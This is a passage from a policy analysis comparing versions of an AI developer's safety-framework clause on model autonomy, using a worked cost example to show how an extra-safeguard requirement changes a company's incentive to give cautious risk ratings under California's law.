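OpenAI would probably have struggled to meet this condition in February 2026, because it had only indirect evidence about the model's autonomy. It would have had to add the safeguards or delay using the model internally. If the model lacked autonomy, either step would have been unnecessary.

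The second version also makes a cautious High rating, like the one OpenAI gave GPT-5.3-Codex for hacking, more expensive. Suppose the ordinary High safeguards cost 10, the extra ones cost 15, and the company believes a cautious rating prevents harm worth 18. Under the original clause, the company chooses the cautious rating because that costs 10, less than the harm it prevents. Under the second version the same rating costs 25, so the company may wait for proof unless it thinks the extra safeguards would prevent at least 7 more in harm. The outside reviewer would therefore need to check the hacking rating as well.

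I would still choose the second version while nobody has a good test of autonomy, because it requires the company to explain what it does not know before it uses the model. A reliable test would make the first version more attractive. But under California's law, developers write their own clauses, and the original wording leaves them more freedom than either replacement.
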